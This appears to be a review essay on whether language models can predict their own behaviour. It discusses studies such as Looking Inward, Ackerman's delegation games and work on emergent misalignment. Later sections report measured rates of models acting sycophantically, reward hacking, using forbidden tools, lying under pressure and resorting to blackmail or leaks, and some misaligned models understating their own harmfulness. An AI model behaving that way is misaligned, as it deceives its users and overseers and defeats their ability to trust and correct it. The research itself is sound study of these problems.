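In this study, accuracy is the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors any one option, right or wrong. If a question has $M$ options and the model chooses option $j$ with probability $p_j$, its consistency is

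$$1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

A model's consistency is 0 if it spreads its choices evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 either way, but its accuracy is 97% if the favored option is correct and 1% if it is wrong.

On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about unfamiliar topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was often very confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the researchers tested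 them on science or medicine. Across test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency.

This fits the formula at the start of the section. Consistency depends only on $\pi$, the model's own distribution of answers, and the ability to predict it carried over to new subjects. To predict accuracy, the model also needs $g$, which it learned only for questions like those it had trained on. On unfamiliar subjects, a model may predict its answer well but misjudge its chance of success because it holds a false belief. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no way to detect such errors itself. Their models were small and answered factual questions without reasoning, so a model that can work through a problem or look something up may do better.

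### Predicting another model's success

A prediction of success can also be accurate without self-knowledge, because some tasks are hard for everyone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the difficulty of a task from the luck of a particular attempt, using untrained agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents' stated confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, but it distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task with AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.65. The number of steps an agent had taken was a better predictor of which of those attempts would succeed than its confidence was.

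If models predict their own success mostly by judging how hard the task is, another model should predict it just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers trained each model to predict whether it would answer questions from the MMLU exam correctly, and whether the other model would. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's success.

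Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would be right about as often as either model. The tie could therefore mean that neither model had learned much about which questions Llama fails.

The other comparisons are stronger evidence. When the predictor was given Llama's answer as well as the question, Qwen judged the answer more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own success better than a copy trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.84. The version trained on eight records had many more examples, but most were about other models. When the researchers trained a similar predictor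 without identifying the model being judged, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

An overall score can still miss a small amount of self-knowledge, because strong models get mostly the same questions right. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by looking only at trivia questions that one of two models answered correctly and the other didn't. The models had the same design but different training text. Model A's average predicted chance of success was 46% on the 650 questions that only it got right, and 41% on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's average was 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. The predictions therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but it shifted them by only 5 points for model A and 7 for model B.

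## Does a correct self-prediction show that a model knows itself?

A mismatched question can make a model seem to know less about itself than it does, but a good score can also overstate its self-knowledge if another model could have made the same predictions. Suppose a hypothetical assistant predicts that it will back down after 30% of objections, and it does. If most assistants back down about that often, it could have learned the figure from text about chatbots, and another model that had read the same text would have made the same correct prediction about it.

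Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states, meaning they can know about those states in a way nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. To test for privileged access in a language model, researchers have the model and an outsider predict the model's behavior from the same evidence. If the model does no better than the outsider, its accuracy is not evidence of privileged access. The result can depend on which outsider the researchers choose.

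### Two models trained on the same facts

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known version of this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their response would be if they were asked to continue a list of animals. The researchers then gave the model the list in a separate conversation, at temperature 0, and checked the prediction. Other questions asked whether the response would be an even number, or whether it would favor the wealth-seeking option. The model had to predict immediately, without written reasoning.

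Models did poorly when they had not been trained to predict themselves. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and its accuracy rose to 49.4%. The test used kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, but it asked about the same properties of the model's behavior.

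That improvement alone doesn't show privileged access, because the training examples contain information about the model that anyone could learn from. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. (They used the first model's behavior after its own training, which had already shifted it slightly.)

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behavior | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behavior |
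|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Testing both directions matters because one model may be better at the task, or easier to predict. Let $a_{XY}$ be the accuracy of model $X$ at predicting model $Y$. Suppose this is the sum of $X$'s skill, the ease of predicting $Y$, and a bonus $s$ when $X$ and $Y$ are the same model. With $L$ for Llama and $G$ for GPT-4o, the skill and ease terms cancel in

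$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{LL} + a_{GG} - a_{LG} - a_{GL}),$$

which gives a bonus of about 15 percentage points. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, with no new hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior would have kept predicting the old responses.

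The advantage had limits. Models could not beat the most-common-answer rule when the response was long, as when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. After training, Llama predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing the most common outcome. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Llama's predictions of its word choices were less accurate (48.5%) than its predictions of its sycophancy, but only the word-choice predictions gave evidence of privileged access. An evaluator who looked only at Llama's own scores would wrongly conclude that it knew its sycophancy much better.

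### Is the hypothetical question just a rephrasing?

When the study came out, a reader objected in an online discussion that fine-tuning might have taught the models to treat the hypothetical question as a rephrasing of the original prompt. A model asked for the third letter of its response to "Laos, Peru, Fiji" could ignore the reference to itself, work out the next country as it normally would, and give its third letter.

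The researchers replied that the two answers are quite different. If the response is "Honduras", the correct prediction is "n", so the model has to work out a property of a response it hasn't written. They chose such properties because a model asked to predict its whole response could get it right by ignoring everything before the prompt. The reader agreed that there was an extra step but doubted that it required introspection.

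The researchers also cited calibration as evidence. If a model would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. The models had been trained only on their most likely answer, yet their predictions came fairly close to the full distribution of their behavior. On one animal task, the average error was 23.0 points without training, 8.7 after a model was trained to predict itself, and 21.3 after it was trained to predict another model. The reader found this somewhat persuasive, but noted that a rephrasing could produce the same match, just as someone who draws numbers from a machine and writes down only the last digits will get the right distribution of last digits without knowing anything about the machine.

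The objection seems right about how the models might do it, and Binder and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism called self-simulation, in which the model computes its response internally and then reads off the property. That would explain the failures with long responses, since a model can't compute a whole movie review before it writes the first word of its prediction. But the objection doesn't remove the 15-point advantage, because an outside model that used the same method would compute its own response instead of the other model's.

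So the advantage is real, but anyone can get the same kind of advantage by doing a task themselves. You can predict the second letter of the next animal you'll name by thinking of an animal, but that doesn't show whether you know how often you lose your temper. The problem extends beyond *Looking Inward*. *Me, Myself, and π* warns that evaluations often fail to separate introspection from general world knowledge or self-simulation.

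A further check would drop the hypothetical and ask the fine-tuned model for the second letter of the next animal in the list. If these answers matched its behavior as often as its answers to the hypothetical question did, asking about "you" would not have made the predictions more accurate.

### From single responses to general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training in 2026, again with 30,000 examples, and then tested whether it helped models predict their rates of behavior across situations. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

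| Model | Always naming the most common answer | Accuracy on single responses, before and after training | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

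Llama's accuracy at predicting single responses rose by 28 points, but its ability to predict its general tendencies barely changed. Its direct predictions on PropensityBench, the evaluation with the forbidden tool, were useless both before and after training. The models' predictions didn't improve consistently even when the models saw the exact test items. Each correlation averages only a few evaluations, so a change as small as Qwen's could be noise, but a skill that carried over from single responses to general tendencies should have produced a larger improvement.

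The single-response gains don't by themselves show privileged access, because Blandfort and Pawar don't report training a second model on the same examples. On DiscrimEval, which evaluates demographic gaps, Llama's self-predictions improved after this training, but predictions based on other models' average behavior improved by about as much. The whole gain could therefore come from Llama's behavior becoming more like theirs.

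One proposed test would check whether models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted. The model would write its response to a test item and then turn that response into a prediction. If its predictions of rates improved, the missing step would be the simulation. Another proposed test compares asking for one overall rate with asking about each item separately and averaging the answers. If averaging works better, the difficulty lies in combining many cases.

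An outsider can also do well when given written records of a model's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates in some conditions and asked them to predict the rest. The average correlation was 0.19, up from 0.04 without the records. But Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The difference of 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) might come from Sonnet 4 being better at reading records than some of the models it judged, but any private knowledge the models had was too small to offset that advantage.

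### How similar is the outsider?

A model may predict its own behavior better than other models can simply because it is more similar to itself than they are. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this problem for *Looking Inward*. Similarly, your identical twin could probably predict your behavior better than a stranger could, without any access to your thoughts. The fairest test therefore compares the model's self-predictions with a near-copy's predictions of the same model.

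They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, where one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. For each pair, they calculated how much more probable a model finds the first sentence:

$$D = \ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2).$$

They also asked the model questions such as which sentence is better English, with "1" or "2" as the answer. From the probabilities of the two answers, they calculated a second preference:

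$$M = \ln P(\text{“1”}) - \ln P(\text{“2”}).$$

They asked about the sentences in both orders to cancel any preference for a position. Then they correlated every model's $M$ with every model's $D$. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its $M$ should correlate more strongly with its own $D$ than with the $D$ of a near-copy.

The models mostly picked the grammatical sentence by either method, but $M$ and $D$ were only weakly related, with correlations no higher than 0.25 within a single model. A model's $M$ correlated with its own $D$ no better than with the $D$ of a copy with a different random start, a version with different final training, or a relative from the same family. The correlation was significantly lower, by 0.03, only for unrelated models. After the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's $M$ matched its own $D$ slightly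 worse than expected, the opposite of what privileged access would produce.

In a second experiment, the models judged which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no correct answer that could lead all the models to the same choice. The models could differ more on these texts, but they again showed no special access to their own probabilities.

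Near-copies may be too demanding a control, because the models that differed only in their random start had such similar values of $D$ that there was little private information for $M$ to reveal. The comparisons within families are more informative, because those models differed more and there was still no advantage.

The bigger limitation is that the question was about English rather than the model. A model can correctly label a sentence grammatical and still assign it a low probability, for example because it contains an unusual construction. The researchers chose grammaticality judgments because linguists treat them as introspection when people make them. But a correct answer about English isn't a failed self-prediction, even when it disagrees with the model's probabilities. To match the question to the measure, an evaluator would have to ask the model which of the two sentences it is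 more likely to write.

The results also don't contradict the main finding of *Looking Inward*, where the advantage appeared in models trained on their own behavior, because Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that compares the two studies, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Guessing the temperature

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a looser standard in 2025, under which a report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers from the sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

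Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. If someone takes a man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, he can correctly report that he has a fever. The fever caused the reading, but he learned about it in the same way as anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues would require a process that is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

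They repeated the elephant task with two GPT and two Gemini models, all since superseded. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a crazy sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence. The models seem to have judged the temperature by the sentence's style, which mostly reflected the instruction.

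The researchers then had every model judge the temperature of sentences, including sentences from other models. They used only sentences from clearly low and clearly high temperatures, and gave the models just the sentence and a description of the request. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. But none of the arrangements beat random guessing, so the results show that models can't do this task, not whether they would do better than an outsider on a task they could do.

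It is also odd to expect a model to know its temperature. The sampling software applies the setting after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model's only evidence of it is the words that the software selects. The model might still have an advantage over an outsider, because it could in principle detect that it had assigned a selected word a low probability, while an outsider would have to guess that probability.

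### Cues in the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a valid test of introspection must require both privileged access and second-order computation. A test doesn't require privileged access if cues in the input are enough to solve it. Second-order computation means that the model's report comes from a representation of its own processing. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the program wouldn't need to represent that state as its own.

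Self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second. A model that works out "Honduras" and reads off a letter uses an internal state that an outsider lacks, but the answer comes from that state, not from a representation of it. Singh and colleagues use a strong notion of introspection here. An evaluator who only wants accurate forecasts can ignore the second condition but still needs the first. If the input is enough to make the forecast, there is no reason to prefer the model's forecast to an outsider's.

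Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how easily a test can fail the first condition. In an earlier study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label calculated from the model's internal activity. It then labeled new sentences with some success, which looked like awareness of that activity. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words alone, and it did at least as well as the model. When they instead used labels based on an internal pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

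The same problem appeared in a study of conflicting beliefs, where a model knows, for example, that the capital of France is Paris but reads that it is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels its internal support for each belief fell into. Llama 3 70B predicted its support for the true belief correctly 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The comparison isn't quite even, since the models learned from 30 examples while the classifier could draw its training set from 450. Still, the classifier's results show that the names alone are enough to make predictions this accurate, perhaps because they indicate how often each place appears in text.

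Evaluators could use the same control for predictions of behavior by training a classifier to predict, from the prompt alone, what a model will do. The harm-level rule in Gondil's refusal study is a crude version of this control.

Singh and colleagues also criticize experiments in which models detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations, such as those in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. But these experiments test whether a model notices a change in its current internal state, which is a different question from whether it can predict its behavior.

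### Decisions instead of statements

Language models are trained on a great deal of introspective writing and can imitate it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore did not ask them about themselves. He adapted a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but may skip a trial when unsure. He tested models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded, on hard science questions and obscure factual ones.

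In the Delegate Game, the model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the aim is to maximize the team's number of right answers. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already recorded the model's answers to every question, so he could check whether it did this.

A model might instead pass on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman adjusted for this statistically, using the subject, the length of the question and, where possible, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right before was at most 0.3. Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. A more direct measure is how evenly the model had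 spread its probabilities over the options. With this measure, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The models often relied on outward signs of difficulty at least as much as on their own uncertainty, and sometimes used those signs badly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough to beat both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a low score could reflect reluctance to delegate rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

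Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can foresee its answer. In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt says that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. A model that knows what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Since any change of wording causes some answers to change, Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said that the response had been lost. If $g$ is the percentage of answers that change in the game and $n$ is the percentage that change in the control, the score is

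$$\frac{g - n}{100 - n}.$$

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control scores 0.5, which is about as high as any model got.

A model could also change its answers without foreseeing them, by choosing at random, choosing something implausible or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman used the models' probabilities to test for these strategies. If a model is avoiding its old answer, it should often pick its earlier second choice, and its probabilities shouldn't become more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, when GPT-4o changed an answer, it picked its earlier second choice 73% of the time on factual questions and 44% on science questions, compared with 33% by chance.

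These models had no special training in self-prediction, so the result usefully complements *Looking Inward*. Both results may depend on the same skill, though. A model can avoid its old answer by computing that answer again internally and rejecting it, which requires no knowledge of its general habits.

Neither game included another model as an outsider. This matters most for the Delegate Game, because the adjustments cover what makes a question hard for people, and different questions may be hard for language models. Xiao and colleagues found that one model can predict another's success on exam questions about as well as its own. A second model could choose which questions the first should delegate. If those choices worked as well as the first model's own, the first model's decisions would show a good sense of which questions are hard for language models, but would not show privileged access.

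### Models trained into a new behavior

The most favorable evidence for self-knowledge comes from experiments that give a model a new habit and then ask about it. General text about AI assistants can't describe a habit that the researchers have just created. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behavior such as writing insecure code or taking high-risk decisions. The examples showed the behavior without describing it, but the models could describe it afterward, for instance by calling their own code insecure.

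Another explanation, suggested by Song and colleagues, is that ordinary training text may already link insecure code with statements about writing dangerous code. Fine-tuning on the code could then make the statements more likely too, without the model examining its own behavior. A second model that read some of the training examples might well use the same link to correctly predict how a model trained on them would describe itself.

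Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made this kind of guess much harder. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each of whom chose among things like condos or vacations according to five features. The researchers drew the importance of each feature at random, between −100 and 100, and included only the choices in the training data. Singh and colleagues call this experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field.

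When asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their actual choices. To test whether an outsider could do as well, the researchers asked the original, untrained models the same questions. Those answers were unrelated to the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos did not help predict them. The models made their choices and reported their weights in separate conversations, so they could not infer the weights from their own choices.

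Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for choices the training hadn't covered. For preferences that nobody had trained into the models, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is good evidence that a model can report a stable tendency that an outsider couldn't guess from the question. However, the outsiders had no examples of the choices. As Singh and colleagues point out, someone who could sample enough choices could estimate the weights, which is how the researchers measured them. The model may also have recalled facts about its preferences that were stored during fine-tuning, which would be just as useful for forecasting as observing its own decisions.

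Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied emergent misalignment, which matters more for safety. It occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code.

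At each stage, the models rated themselves on traits such as good or evil and harmless or harmful. In one method, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. To measure behavior, the researchers drew ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts, and another model graded how harmful they were. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
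|---|---|---|
| After training on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same models after retraining | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After training on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same models after retraining | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had a measured harmfulness of 0.07 and rated themselves close to 0. Across 15 versions (three originals, six misaligned models and six retrained ones), self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But Vaugrante and colleagues compared models with their own earlier and later versions, not with an outsider's predictions, which could also have been accurate. If harmfulness had risen without overlap from the originals to the retrained models to the misaligned ones, someone who knew only each version's group could have predicted harmfulness with a rank correlation of 0.93.

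The trivia models' ratings have a simpler possible explanation. These models had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" would have been a wrong answer for the original model when asked whether it was harmless or harmful. A trained model could choose "harmful" out of the same habit, without noticing anything about its behavior. This explanation fits the models trained on insecure code less well, and they also rated themselves as more harmful than the original models rated themselves, though the increase was smaller than for the trivia models. Some of that smaller increase could come from less consistent answers, since choosing between the traits at random would give 0.5.

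The retrained trivia models seem to have understated their harmfulness, rating themselves at 0.14 when their measured score was 0.43, but part of that gap could be a scoring artifact. The researchers counted only the most harmful of the ten replies to each prompt. If a model gave a harmful reply 10% of the time, about 65% of prompts would get at least one harmful reply in ten. A low self-rating could therefore describe the model's usual behavior accurately and still fall far below the measured score.

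*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate behavior alone often can't establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence of the mechanism inside the model. Forecasters can do without that evidence. They could give an outside predictor some of the misaligned model's replies, have it estimate the harmfulness score, and check whether the model's own estimate is closer.

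## How well do models predict themselves when they see exactly what will be measured?

If a model has read the exact questions it will be tested on, a vague description can't explain a poor prediction. Blandfort and Pawar gave models three levels of information about each condition and compared the resulting predictions with the same measured rates.

At the lowest level, the model read only a short description of the situation. At the next level, it also saw its own measured rates in other conditions of the same evaluation, presented as earlier questions with the correct answers filled in. At the highest level, it read a description of the measurement and then an exact test item, such as an exam question and the user's objection, and predicted its own outcome on that item. The researchers asked about up to 20 items per condition, one at a time, and averaged the model's predictions.

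The average correlation between a model's answers about itself and its behavior rose from 0.04 with the description to 0.19 with the model's own record and 0.24 with the exact items. The last three columns of the table show three controls, which replace those answers with something else.

| Evaluation | Description | Own record | Exact items | Exact items, asked about AI agents in general | Exact items, other models' answers about themselves | Other models' measured behavior |
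|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic gap in decisions | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Forbidden airline changes | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
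| Transfers to a human | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or lethal inaction | 0.19 | none | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Noise in the measured rates doesn't explain the low correlation of 0.24, because the median ratio of the correlation to its noise ceiling was only 0.27. Showing models the exact items reduced absolute error only from 25 points to 23, although it reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 9.

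Compared with the description, seeing the items helped most on exam accuracy and the demographic gap, where the correlation rose by 0.37. It did not help in the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction. In those scenarios, the model could read the full system prompt and every email, about 12,000 characters per condition, but still predicted a rate of 0 almost every time.

Describing the procedure without the items did not help, and it had made some models deny more. So the account of the measurement that models received with the exact items does not seem to explain their improvement. In the smaller models, predictions made with the exact items had an average correlation 0.24 higher than predictions made with the procedure alone, and they did better in 14 of the 17 cases the researchers could compare.

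### Could someone else have made the same predictions?

Asking about AI agents in general, with the same items, gave a correlation of 0.28. In a paired comparison, the correlation for models' answers about themselves was 0.03 lower (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so removing "you" from the question did not detectably reduce the correlation. Removing "you" also cut the average understatement from 9 points to 2. For the six harmful behaviors, answers about "you" were still 9 points lower than answers about AI agents in general, compared with 15 points lower when models had only the description.

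Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model better than its own answers did, at 0.35. This comparison favors the other models, because it averages about ten sets of answers and so cancels much of their individual noise. If each of $k$ predictors has a correlation of $r$ with the target and $\rho$ with every other predictor, their average has a correlation of

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

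With ten predictors, $r = 0.25$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, that is 0.34. Averaging alone could therefore account for the lead.

A fairer test takes one model's answers at a time and compares them with every model's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. In the development conditions, the advantage for a model's own behavior had seemed concentrated in exam accuracy (0.17) and the forbidden-tool test (0.21). In the final test, the advantage was 0.03 for exam accuracy and −0.11 for the forbidden-tool test.

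Even a real advantage of this kind might not come from self-knowledge. The researchers showed the six smaller models exact exam questions and asked how a named model would do on them. Predictions about another model fitted the predictor's own accuracy (0.28) better than that model's accuracy (0.21). A model probably begins to work out the answer when it reads a question, and its own difficulty then affects its forecast for any model.

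Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models from their records better than the models predicted themselves (0.28 against 0.19), but it may just have been better at reading the records. To control for that, the researchers had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's. With the reader held fixed, models did not benefit from reading their own records. The useful information was in the record, and any of these models could use it about equally well.

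The best predictor was the cross-model mean, at 0.53, which averages other models' measured rates in the same conditions. It is a poor standard for judging a model's self-knowledge because it uses test results the model didn't have, and Blandfort and Pawar don't require self-predictions to beat it. But for an evaluator who has already tested several similar models, it is a better forecast than the model's self-predictions.

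They used it instead to remove what models have in common. Let $r_{qm}$ be the correlation between a model's predictions and its behavior, $r_{qs}$ the correlation between its predictions and the cross-model mean, and $r_{ms}$ the correlation between its behavior and that mean. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{qm} - r_{qs}\,r_{ms}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{qs}^2)(1-r_{ms}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{qs}$ is 0.4, and $r_{qm}$ and $r_{ms}$ equal their sycophancy averages of 0.37 and 0.67, the partial correlation is 0.15. Well over half of the apparent success would then come from knowing what models share.

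Across the evaluations, predictions made with the exact items had an average partial correlation of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), mostly from sycophancy (0.21) and the demographic gap (0.15). When models saw only the description, the average was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The 0.12 is the study's best evidence of self-knowledge, but it is weak because a model could also achieve it by noticing something in the items that makes assistants in general more likely to misbehave, if the average for this particular group of models happened not to reflect it.

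### How much was there to know?

If all models behaved identically, a model with perfect self-knowledge would do no better than one that knew only about AI assistants in general. The controls are informative only where models differ. To estimate how much they differ, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behavior and the cross-model mean, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. The share is the part of the reliable variation between conditions that other models' behavior doesn't account for. Rearranging the formula gives the score, as a fraction of the ceiling, of a predictor that knows exactly what models share and nothing else.

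| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Score from shared knowledge alone, as a fraction of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden airline changes | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Demographic gap in decisions | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Transfers to a human | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy and lying under pressure fall between the forbidden-tool test and reward hacking.

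Models find the same exam subjects hard, so shared knowledge alone could reach 98% of the ceiling on exam accuracy. The near tie between questions about "you" (0.43) and generic questions (0.40) is therefore almost no evidence about self-knowledge. Airline policy left far more to know about each model, but the final test had only seven conditions, too few to measure well either the predictions or the share of the ceiling that shared knowledge could reach.

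The demographic test is the most informative because it had 33 conditions, the item contained everything the model would see when making the decision, and about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Yet asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general both gave 0.26. This result covers only seven of the twelve model entries, because the measured gaps for the other five were too noisy to score.

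The model-specific share is also only an upper limit on what a model could report. A model might reliably favor one group of applicants in parole decisions without having learned anything in training that lets it describe that habit. And the estimate depends on which other models are in the comparison, because adding close relatives of a model would make its behavior look less distinctive.

### Long tasks and well-behaved models

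In the four evaluations where the model acts as an agent, the "exact items" included only the opening state. A model that reads an airline customer's first message can't see what the customer will demand ten messages later. Across the results in the first table, self-predictions averaged 0.31 on the five evaluations with short exchanges and 0.14 on the four agentic ones. The average for the generic question fell by about as much, from 0.37 to 0.16, which suggests that long interactions are hard to forecast whoever the question is about.

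Of the 108 combinations of model entry and evaluation, the researchers excluded six because the measurements were too noisy and nine because the model never showed the behavior in any test condition. Eight of those nine involved frontier models, such as GPT-5.5, which never used the forbidden tool in the forbidden-tool test.

Given only the description, every model in the study predicted 0 throughout the forbidden-tool test. GPT-5.5 never used the tool, so its prediction was exactly right. The published averages exclude such cases, because a correlation can't be computed when the values don't vary. GPT-5.5's success would be weak evidence of self-knowledge anyway, since the models that did use the tool also predicted 0.

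To compare frontier models with smaller ones, Blandfort and Pawar used only four evaluations with short text exchanges. Given a description, frontier models did 0.02 better (−0.12 to +0.17). That interval includes a useful improvement, so the result doesn't rule out that frontier models predict themselves better. Given the exact items, frontier models averaged 0.36 and smaller models 0.32.

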